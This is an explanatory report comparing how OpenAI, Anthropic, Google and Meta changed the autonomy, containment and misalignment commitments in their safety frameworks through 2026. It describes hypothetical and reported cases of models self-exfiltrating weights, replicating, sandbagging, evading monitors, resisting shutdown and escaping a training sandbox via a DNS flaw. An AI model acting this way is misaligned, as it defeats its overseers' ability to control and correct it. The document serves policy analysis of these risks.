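# Should AI developers narrow or drop autonomy and containment commitments in their safety frameworks?

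## What are safety frameworks, and what are autonomy and containment risks?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tests its models for and sets out what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to pose them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had published frameworks by March 2026. Frameworks cover only very serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

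Developers wrote these documents voluntarily, and each can rewrite its own. Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "our voluntary framework". Williams and Freund point out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since based regulation on the frameworks.

Much of what the frameworks cover is misuse, such as a person using a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The debate over narrowing commitments concerns autonomy and containment risks, in which the model itself acts beyond anyone's supervision or outside the limits its developer set.

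### Five steps from threat to decision

Companies differ in the details, but the machinery has five steps, and OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows all of them. (The version described here dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way.)

Developing a safety framework begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to severe harm. For example, serious cyberattacks require skilled labour, which limits how many criminals can mount. An AI model that could do this work would remove that limit, and attacks could grow in number and scale.

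The next component is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers a response. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A threshold can also be a number. Anthropic once set its self-replication threshold at passing at least half of a set of tasks, where succeeding in one attempt out of ten counted as a pass. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of company policies with government guidance, objected that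 such a figure is hard to translate into risk to society.

The developer then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores, and may add slower studies by human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker would try to get round refusals, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level between rounds of testing. Test scores alone are rarely enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a log of updates to its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

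When a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires safeguards. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, it needs protections against misuse before external release, as well as tighter security around its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. At the Critical level, safeguards are required starting in development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

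Finally, someone decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement.

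Developers also differ in how firmly they commit to stopping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic has since removed that wording.

### When the model is the source of the harm

Autonomy risk is the risk of severe harm from a model that pursues long tasks without human direction, including by acquiring resources or copying itself. OpenAI uses the term "long-range autonomy" for the underlying ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. For example, if an operator told an agent to make money and then stopped watching it, the agent might break into several payment systems over the next month.

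Containment risk is the risk that a model reaches systems, data or networks its developer meant to keep it from. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A model that can exploit a gap in the boundary can cause this kind of breach without a month-long plan or a hostile aim.

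Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary computers can run the model. For example, a coding agent with access to company storage might upload its weights to a server rented under a false name. Autonomous replication means that a model obtains money and computing power, keeps itself running without human help, and starts more copies of itself. It might do this by taking freelance programming jobs to pay for hosting. Either can happen without the other, since an exfiltrated copy may sit unused on a disk, and a model whose weights are already public can replicate without exfiltrating itself.

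A model is scheming when it appears to comply while secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. For example, it might deliberately fail a test for dangerous abilities so that its developer releases it without restrictions, a tactic researchers call sandbagging. The evidence for scheming so far comes largely from constructed situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described models that had plotted and deceived to reach their goals "at least in test scenarios".

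To guard against all of these, developers monitor models, isolate them and limit their access. These control measures are meant to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's examples include restricting a model's internet access and credentials, requiring human approval for its actions, and logging those actions in a database that nobody can edit. Business Today reported that in the September breach, monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This was fast, but the model was already outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from an earlier incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone to contain highly capable models.

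Autonomy and containment commitments are meant to prevent loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Google DeepMind (2025) used similar terms when it extended its framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators. If an agent with administrator rights revoked its engineers' access as they tried to switch it off, they would have lost control of it, perhaps briefly. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether loss of control happens depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Of these, a framework is supposed to settle in advance whether developers are willing to hold a model back.

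### Could it, and would it?

These risks depend on both a model's capability, which is what it could do if it tried or if someone told it to, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do in practice. With misuse, the attacker supplies the intention, so a developer can focus mostly on what the model can do and who has access to it. When nobody has asked for the harm, the developer also has to know about the model's propensity.

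The frameworks mix capability and propensity. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy purely as an ability, but defines "undermining safeguards" as "ability and propensity". Google sets its lowest misalignment threshold by capability. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may still deploy a model past that threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats capability and propensity separately. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

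The separation matters because the claim that a model couldn't do something is comparatively easy to test but weakens with each stronger model. The claim that it wouldn't do it can hold however strong the model gets, but the evidence is the model's behaviour, much of it in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently there. Anthropic's report lists this recognition, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its own argument, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

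### Three threats to the weights

Outside thieves, malicious employees and the model itself could each take a model's weights, but outside thieves must first get into the developer's systems. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to make theft by hackers harder. Anthropic's earlier security plans, published in 2024, included scanning third-party software, sweeping offices for listening devices and planting fake weights as bait.

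A malicious employee already has inside access, so the defences are background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and rules that prevent anyone from reaching the model weights alone. A security standard written with hackers in mind can leave this threat out. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic expressly excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply.

Defenses against outsiders do little to contain the model, which is even further inside the company's systems. The servers that run it must load its weights, it often holds legitimate credentials because its work requires them, and it can't be screened with a background check. If it also writes or reviews the company's code, it may be helping to maintain its own safeguards. OpenAI counts planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code and colluding with the models that oversee it among the ways a model could undermine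 those safeguards.

Some defences work against all three. Cutting a cluster off from the internet stops any of them from sending the weights out, and requiring two people to approve any access to weights also helps against each to a degree. Google relies on this overlap when it states that its security mitigations "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". That argument is fair for copying, but it doesn't cover harm that a model can do from where it already is. Anthropic, for instance, has a threshold for models that could sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety, which such a model could do without moving its weights. In its plans for monitoring its own development work, Anthropic now treats AI systems, alongside humans, as insiders to watch.

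### Four ways to narrow a framework

Scope narrowing is any change that leaves a risk with less coverage than before. It takes four forms, here with invented examples:

- Deletion: version 4 of a framework has no entry for self-replication, which version 3 covered with a threshold and a pause.
- Downgrading to research: the developer moves self-replication to a list of topics it "continues to study", and no finding about a topic on that list can delay a release.
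- Merging into another category: the developer folds containment into cybersecurity, so that a model which slips out of its sandbox counts only if it can also break into hardened targets.
- Weakening the response: the threshold for scheming stays the same word for word, but crossing it now leads to a published memo where it used to stop deployment.

Deletions are easy to spot, but other changes take closer reading. A framework can list a risk without committing the developer to do anything about it. For example, the misalignment levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 were "intended for illustration only" and had no explicit criteria for accepting or refusing a risk. Merging risk categories can widen coverage if the joint category brings a firm response to a risk that had none. The useful test is to compare what the developer must do, and on which findings, before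 and after the change.

### The dispute

The first argument for narrowing is that if nobody can say what would show that a model has crossed a line, the executives who want to release it can always conclude that it hasn't, and no outsider can prove them wrong. OpenAI therefore makes measurability a condition for tracking a risk. Executives have even more reason to reach that conclusion when crossing the line would be expensive. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. A second argument is that a separate autonomy category may be redundant. A model that escapes and does catastrophic damage presumably has to attack computers, improve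 itself or get its weights out, and a developer with good security and good thresholds for cyberattack and AI research would already be watching for that. A separate category would then take staff away from tests that produce clear results. Finally, a company that stops alone may let developers with weaker protections take the lead, which is Anthropic's main reason for no longer making some of its commitments unilaterally.

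Defenders of the commitments reply that a risk does not shrink because the tests for it are poor. In this area, poor tests can be a symptom of the risk, since a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) spoils the measurement that would justify a safeguard. Defenders can also quote OpenAI, which warns that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". On that view, managing the other categories of risk depends on containment, so it is a mistake to fold containment into one of them. Much of the danger also arises inside the company before release, when the public sees little and depends on the developer's prior commitments. A commitment that lapses when it becomes hard to keep offers no protection when commercial pressure is greatest. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that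 Anthropic's current policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Williams and Freund sympathize with the change but share part of the worry. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and that the world would have learned something from an actual pause that it will not learn from a published risk report.

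## What have the labs removed, downgraded or added since 2023?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all removed or downgraded their original thresholds for models that can copy themselves and keep running without help. Over the same period, all three wrote more about models that deceive their developers or evade oversight, and Meta added a section on loss of control. The labs have also changed what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened some of the firm promises they made in 2023, while Google and Meta now require assessments of misalignment or loss of control that their first frameworks did not.

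### OpenAI breaks up "model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from Low to Critical. One way for a model to reach Medium for autonomy was to reliably carry out chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or completing a job on the freelancing site Fiverr. A model reached High if it could do open-ended machine-learning work in a real company codebase, and that work would be a significant step towards the model improving itself.

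A model could reach Critical in three ways. It could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy itself out past the security OpenAI had at the time, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI worried about the first two because such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

OpenAI (2023) said it would deploy a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and develop a model further only if it scored High or lower. If a model was going to reach High before safeguards were applied, OpenAI would strengthen its security against exfiltration. To protect against Critical risk, it also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start a task at that level of danger unless someone explicitly told it to.

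Beyond that sentence, the beta contained little about alignment. It placed tests for deception in the persuasion category, whose thresholds covered elections, scams and propaganda but not a model misleading its own developer. OpenAI described its estimates of the risk levels as speculative and expected to revise them.

In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped autonomy as a category with its own thresholds. Autonomous AI research became a separate tracked category, called AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, as did two risks that had no category before, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for a tracked category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the tracked categories as areas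 with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Nuclear and radiological risks also lost their thresholds and moved to the research categories, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework deleted the commitment on self-exfiltration and merged part of the risk into cybersecurity. Under the beta, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that could copy itself past the company's current security unless it first brought the risk back down to High. No threshold in version 2 mentions this ability. The closest text is a warning in the cybersecurity category about models that combine long-range autonomy with the ability to bypass sandboxing or monitoring. But that warning accompanies a threshold for automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or for automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. If an engineer left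 a storage password in a configuration file and a model used it to upload its own weights, the model would have exfiltrated itself without showing either of the abilities in that threshold.

OpenAI kept an entry for replication but narrowed its definition. In version 2, replication means the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". So a model that pays for its servers by hacking banks falls under the cybersecurity category. The replication entry still covers something like a model that runs an enormous fraud from rented servers without unusual skill at hacking, biology or AI research. OpenAI's listed response to such a model is to make replication a tracked category, so it would amend the framework first, and safeguards would follow from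 that.

The research categories still have some effect. They have no thresholds, but OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each:

- If a model has long-range autonomy and is also at High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment.
- If a model in that position can or does undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to hold up anyway.
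- If a model sandbags, OpenAI would find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI has downgraded long-range autonomy from a danger in itself to something that makes other dangers worse. If a model that can work alone for weeks is also at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI has to explain why the model won't do serious harm of its own accord. But if that model is just below High in all three tracked categories, its autonomy triggers no requirements.

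Self-improvement stayed a tracked category, but a model now has to do more to reach Critical. In the beta, one example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that could find and validate a way to make training twice as efficient in its use of computing power. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. A model could meet the first description long before it met the second. This kind of narrowing does not fit neatly into any of the four forms, because the category and the response are both still there, and OpenAI has only moved the line. (It moved some lines the other way. Critical in cybersecurity used to require working attacks on all software projects, and now requires them on many hardened, real-world critical systems.)

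Version 2 also requires less of OpenAI than the beta did when a model reaches High for self-improvement. Under the beta, OpenAI could not deploy a model rated High for autonomy until safeguards had lowered its score to Medium. In version 2, the only specific requirement at High for self-improvement is tighter security. A general rule still requires OpenAI to minimise the associated risk of severe harm before it deploys any model at High, but the requirements for self-improvement omit the safeguards against misalignment that are listed for cybersecurity.

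Version 2 was an expansion in one important respect, which is the company's own use of its models. The beta defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". Version 2 also applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than what came before. And if a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. To show that these are adequate, it can argue for one or more of five claims:

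- The model isn't capable of carrying out the harm autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems watch it closely enough to stop it.
- It has no access to the tools or systems it would need.

The first of these claims depends on tests of long-range autonomy, so OpenAI still has to measure that ability to make the claim. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the coverage of misalignment during internal deployment much better than the beta's single sentence, but still called the new version "totally inadequate" on misalignment, partly because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. That objection is fair, since the company's leaders decide what "sufficiently minimize" means. But they also decided what counted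 as a Medium score under the beta, so the old rule was less firm than it looked.

### The successor promised in August 2026

Constantin reports that when OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in August 2026, the company felt that the existing version, mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI said outside organisations would help revise it. The company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework a month earlier.

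The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not appeared by early November 2026. The company's *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November on subjects such as detecting misalignment and stopping AI workloads, as well as an updated Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave), but not the new framework.

OpenAI has meanwhile announced new practices outside the framework:

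- In August it made monitoring mandatory during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its most capable models. Constantin puts the cost at roughly 20% more computing, and the aim is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.
- In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".
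- In November OpenAI said it believed frontier training should take place with no live internet access. It also described monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

These practices deal with containment more directly than anything in version 2. For example, version 2 lists limits on internet access only as one possible safeguard and doesn't require OpenAI to take models off the live internet during training. But the practices are only described in several posts as what OpenAI does now, so OpenAI can drop one without issuing a new version of its framework, and no change log would record it. Version 2 also requires OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to review and approve threat models, whereas the November post says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

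OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, lists loss of control as a key risk category, but the company's separate voluntary framework has no tracked category for it.

### Anthropic turns a threshold into a checkpoint

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) tied stronger safeguards to early signs of autonomous replication, measured by whether a model passed half the tasks in a set. Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. This change weakened the response and, in practice, came close to downgrading it to research.

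In its log for that version, Anthropic acknowledged that it had already replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with different ones, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It thought the new tests better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. A precise test can go out of date quickly. This pass mark lasted 13 months, and the original tasks were replaced sooner.

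Once replication was no longer a threshold, the ability to automate AI research became the main trigger for commitments on autonomy. In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic split its threshold for this ability into a lower level, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher level, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The lower level triggered Anthropic's main duty on misalignment, which was to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

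This arrangement resembles the merger Google made a year later. Skill at AI research is a reasonable warning sign, because a model that does much of a lab's research has many chances to sabotage it. But it is an indirect sign, since a model that was poor at research but worked unsupervised on the company's security systems could do a lot of damage without triggering the affirmative case.

Anthropic went further on misalignment than its policy required. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower research threshold. In February 2026 it published the report for Opus 4.6, although it had judged that model to be below the threshold and the policy still did not require one.

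Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and was a complete rewrite. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models together. It also ended the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. For autonomy and containment, this means Anthropic now has to report on risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, but a bad report is less likely to lead to a pause.

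The next three updates were smaller. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that by AI doubling the rate of progress it meant that AI capabilities overall must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the reading it chose is probably the harder one to meet, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast don't get twice as many chips. Version 3.1 also makes clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, which it could always do, but this does not require it to pause.

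Version 3.2, also from April, strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, mainly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) has a row for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which separates Anthropic's plan for itself from its recommendation to the industry. This distinction matters when comparing the version with earlier ones. The 2023 policy set out what Anthropic would do, so only the company's own plan can replace those commitments. The recommendation covers what Anthropic thinks every developer should do, and it can be very strict without obliging Anthropic to do anything until the others agree.

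### Google replaces self-copying with stealth

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced it with two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control while seeming to cooperate. Google defined the lower level much as it now defines its lowest misalignment threshold. At the higher level, Google could not rule out that the model would undermine human control, even when monitoring the model's outputs.

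Version 3.0 (September 2025) widened this to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators, for example by resisting shutdown, but its misalignment levels were only illustrative.

In version 3.1 (April 2026) Google merged misalignment with machine-learning research. The main effect was to widen coverage, because Google gave the lower misalignment level, now called Stealth and Situational Awareness, a procedure that it had lacked. Once a model reaches it, Google has to do three things:

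- It carries out periodic assessments of the remaining misalignment risk, and may take into account the model's abilities, its tendencies and Google's defences.
- It gets approval from its governance function before releasing the model externally or putting it to high-risk use inside the company. Examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.
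- It adds safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. One example is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

The new stealth level is only a "tracked" level, however, and Google promises less for it than for its critical levels. At a critical level, Google must support its risk assessment with a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Critical levels also have alert thresholds and recommended security standards, and Google aims to inform the authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. None of this applies to the stealth level. Google can also keep developing a model at that level without first finding the risk acceptable, because it requires that finding only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment.

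Google has removed the higher misalignment level and now deals with severe misalignment through its two critical levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model that is mediocre at AI research but can reliably fool every monitor Google has would stay at the tracked level, and Google would never have to write a safety case about its misalignment. Such a model may never exist, because abilities tend to improve together. But Google treated stealth under monitoring as a separate danger in version 2.0, and it gives no argument in version 3.1 that research skill is a good proxy for stealth.

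Version 3.1 also has no level for replication. A model that could rent servers and run copies of itself would have met a critical level in 2024. Today it would meet one only if it was also very good at AI research or gave people substantial help with cyberattacks, weapons or large-scale manipulation.

### Meta adds loss of control

In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework that builds on the company's earlier Frontier AI Framework. The new framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, in a new section, loss of control. Meta says it now evaluates how models behave when they have more autonomy, and whether the controls on that behaviour work as intended. It also says it will deploy only models that meet the framework's standards, and will publish a report with the results, the reasons for its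 decision and the limitations of its tests.

Muse Spark was the first model to go through this process. Meta concluded that it lacked the autonomous capability to pose a risk of loss of control. That argument rests on capability alone, so Meta will need a different one when its models become more capable.

Meta applies the same standards to models whose weights it publishes. The safety of these models depends almost entirely on testing before release, because a developer cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers.

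In 2025, OpenAI credited Meta's earlier framework with helping to inform OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories. Replication and long-range autonomy did not meet those criteria. A year later, Meta unexpectedly expanded its own framework to cover loss of control.

### Is there a general narrowing?

The table lists the main changes by date. It leaves out changes that have little to do with autonomy or containment, as well as Anthropic's May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders from a security standard.

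| Developer | Date | Old text | New text | Form of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Threshold for autonomous replication, which triggers stronger safeguards | Checkpoint, which triggers more testing and preparation | Weaker response |
| Google | February 2025 | Critical level for models that run copies of themselves on rented hardware | No such level | Deletion |
| Google | February 2025 | No levels for deception | Two levels for deceptive alignment | Expansion |
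| OpenAI | April 2025 | Replication is one route to Critical | Research category with a narrower definition | Downgrade to research |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Self-exfiltration past current security is one route to Critical | No threshold; a warning about bypassing sandboxes under cybersecurity | Deletion, with partial merger |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Fully autonomous AI research is one route to Critical | Separate tracked category with a more demanding Critical level | Higher threshold |
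| OpenAI | April 2025 | One sentence on alignment; deception tests under persuasion | Research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards; misalignment safeguards for some internal use | Expansion |
| Google | September 2025 | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment, including interference with shutdown, with illustrative levels | Expansion without a firm response |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Case on misalignment once a model crosses a research threshold; commitment to pause | Risk Reports on all deployed models; no commitment to pause alone | Wider reporting, weaker response |
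| Meta | April 2026 | No section on loss of control | New section, with evaluations before release | Expansion |
| Google | April 2026 | Exploratory misalignment domain | One tracked level in a joint domain, with a required risk assessment | Merger with a firmer response |

The changes differ too much in importance for a count of the rows to settle the question. OpenAI gave up a rule that could have halted a model's development when it removed self-exfiltration from its Critical level. Adding sandbagging as a research category gave it a subject to study and a sensible way to interpret test results, but that doesn't offset the loss of the rule.

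The labs have narrowed their commitments mainly on replication and self-exfiltration. But coverage of deception, sabotage and resistance to control has grown since 2023, and OpenAI and Google have both added rules about using models inside the company, where a misaligned model would have the most access.

Replication was an odd risk to drop, because it was one of the easier ones to describe. A tester can check whether a model can rent a server, install software and earn money online. Google dropped a level of this kind in the same update that added deceptive alignment, which is much harder to test for, so difficulty of measurement can't fully explain what the developers dropped. They may have come to see replication as less dangerous than sabotage from within, or as something a model could do only if it already had other dangerous abilities.

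In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic said that certain abilities would stop a release, or stop development, until safeguards were in place. Google and Meta at first had no firm procedure for misalignment, but now require an assessment. All four developers now do roughly the same thing with a model that is hard to control but not exceptional at hacking, biology or AI research. They test the model, write up the risk, and let people inside the company decide whether the risk is acceptable.

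## Should a framework leave out risks that cannot be measured?

OpenAI removed replication and long-range autonomy from its tracked categories in April 2025. It did so under a general rule that a risk gets no threshold if the company has no good way to measure it, however much harm it might do. Unlike the argument from competition, this reasoning would apply even to a developer with no rivals.

### The five criteria

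OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI (the most advanced models) would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI "can construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model that ends in harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, such as thousands of deaths.
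- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The definition of "measurable" is fairly easy to meet, because it requires only that OpenAI could construct or adopt a suitable test. OpenAI's announcement set a higher standard, describing the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations. A developer could certainly build a test of whether a model can rent a server and copy itself onto it, but that doesn't show that anyone had a mature test of that kind in April 2025. Much of the disagreement over replication comes from confusing these two standards.

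### Why the research categories fall short

OpenAI does not say which criterion each research category fails. In general, it puts a capability in a research category either because the capability needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. OpenAI adds more specific detail for three of the five categories. The last column of the table is an inference from OpenAI's reasons and definitions.

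| Research category | OpenAI's reason | Criterion most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | The threat model is not mature enough | Plausible, and perhaps measurable |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | The threat model is not mature enough | Plausible, and perhaps measurable |
| Sandbagging | Nothing specific, but it fits the description of a capability that undermines safeguards | Measurable, and plausible too, since the harm would come through some other capability |
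| Undermining safeguards | Nothing specific, but it fits the same description | Measurable, and plausible too, for the same reason |
| Nuclear and radiological | Nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, and there are high physical barriers such as access to fissile material | Measurable |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarised the research categories as areas with limited understanding or insufficient evaluation methods. For replication and long-range autonomy, OpenAI's stated reason was limited understanding, as it said it lacked a mature account of how these abilities would lead to severe harm. In a note on why it split up model autonomy, OpenAI wrote that its tests for self-improvement are distinct from "those applicable to" the other two, which implies that some tests for them existed.

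OpenAI also made replication harder to measure by redefining it. The 2023 threshold required only profitable survival and replication, but the 2025 definition also requires severe harm. A tester can check in a sandbox whether a model copies itself and pays its hosting bills, but nobody can run a realistic test of whether it would go on to cause a catastrophe.

### The argument for studying first

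Set out in full, the case for leaving such risks out of the tracked categories is roughly this:

1. A commitment to act when a model becomes dangerous needs a test that shows when that has happened.
2. Nobody has an adequate test for replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging or the undermining of safeguards.
3. A developer that commits anyway will ignore the commitment or apply it arbitrarily, and will take effort away from risks it knows how to reduce.
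4. So the developer should study these risks first and commit once it has a test.

According to ailabwatch, observing a model's behaviour cannot produce strong evidence that it isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happens during testing. More tests of the same kind would not help much.

The beta version of OpenAI's framework included an untestable commitment to cover "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had yet identified. ailabwatch welcomed the commitment's removal, writing that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

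Tracking a risk also takes work. OpenAI has to maintain a threat model that its Safety Advisory Group approves, test for the capability at every covered release, and prepare safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the company wanted to shift its efforts towards safeguards against the most severe risks. She called signs that models behave differently in tests or hide their abilities "very much early glimmers" that OpenAI wanted to understand, and said the framework was not all of the company's safety work.

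An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI made the same argument about persuasion in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to deal with it through its terms of service.

Another argument, which applies even if the tests are good, is that a capability does not cause harm by itself. A model that copies itself to a rented server would have to do something else to cause a disaster. On this view, a developer that sets a threshold for self-copying alone may stop its work over something harmless.

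### Does a commitment need a test?

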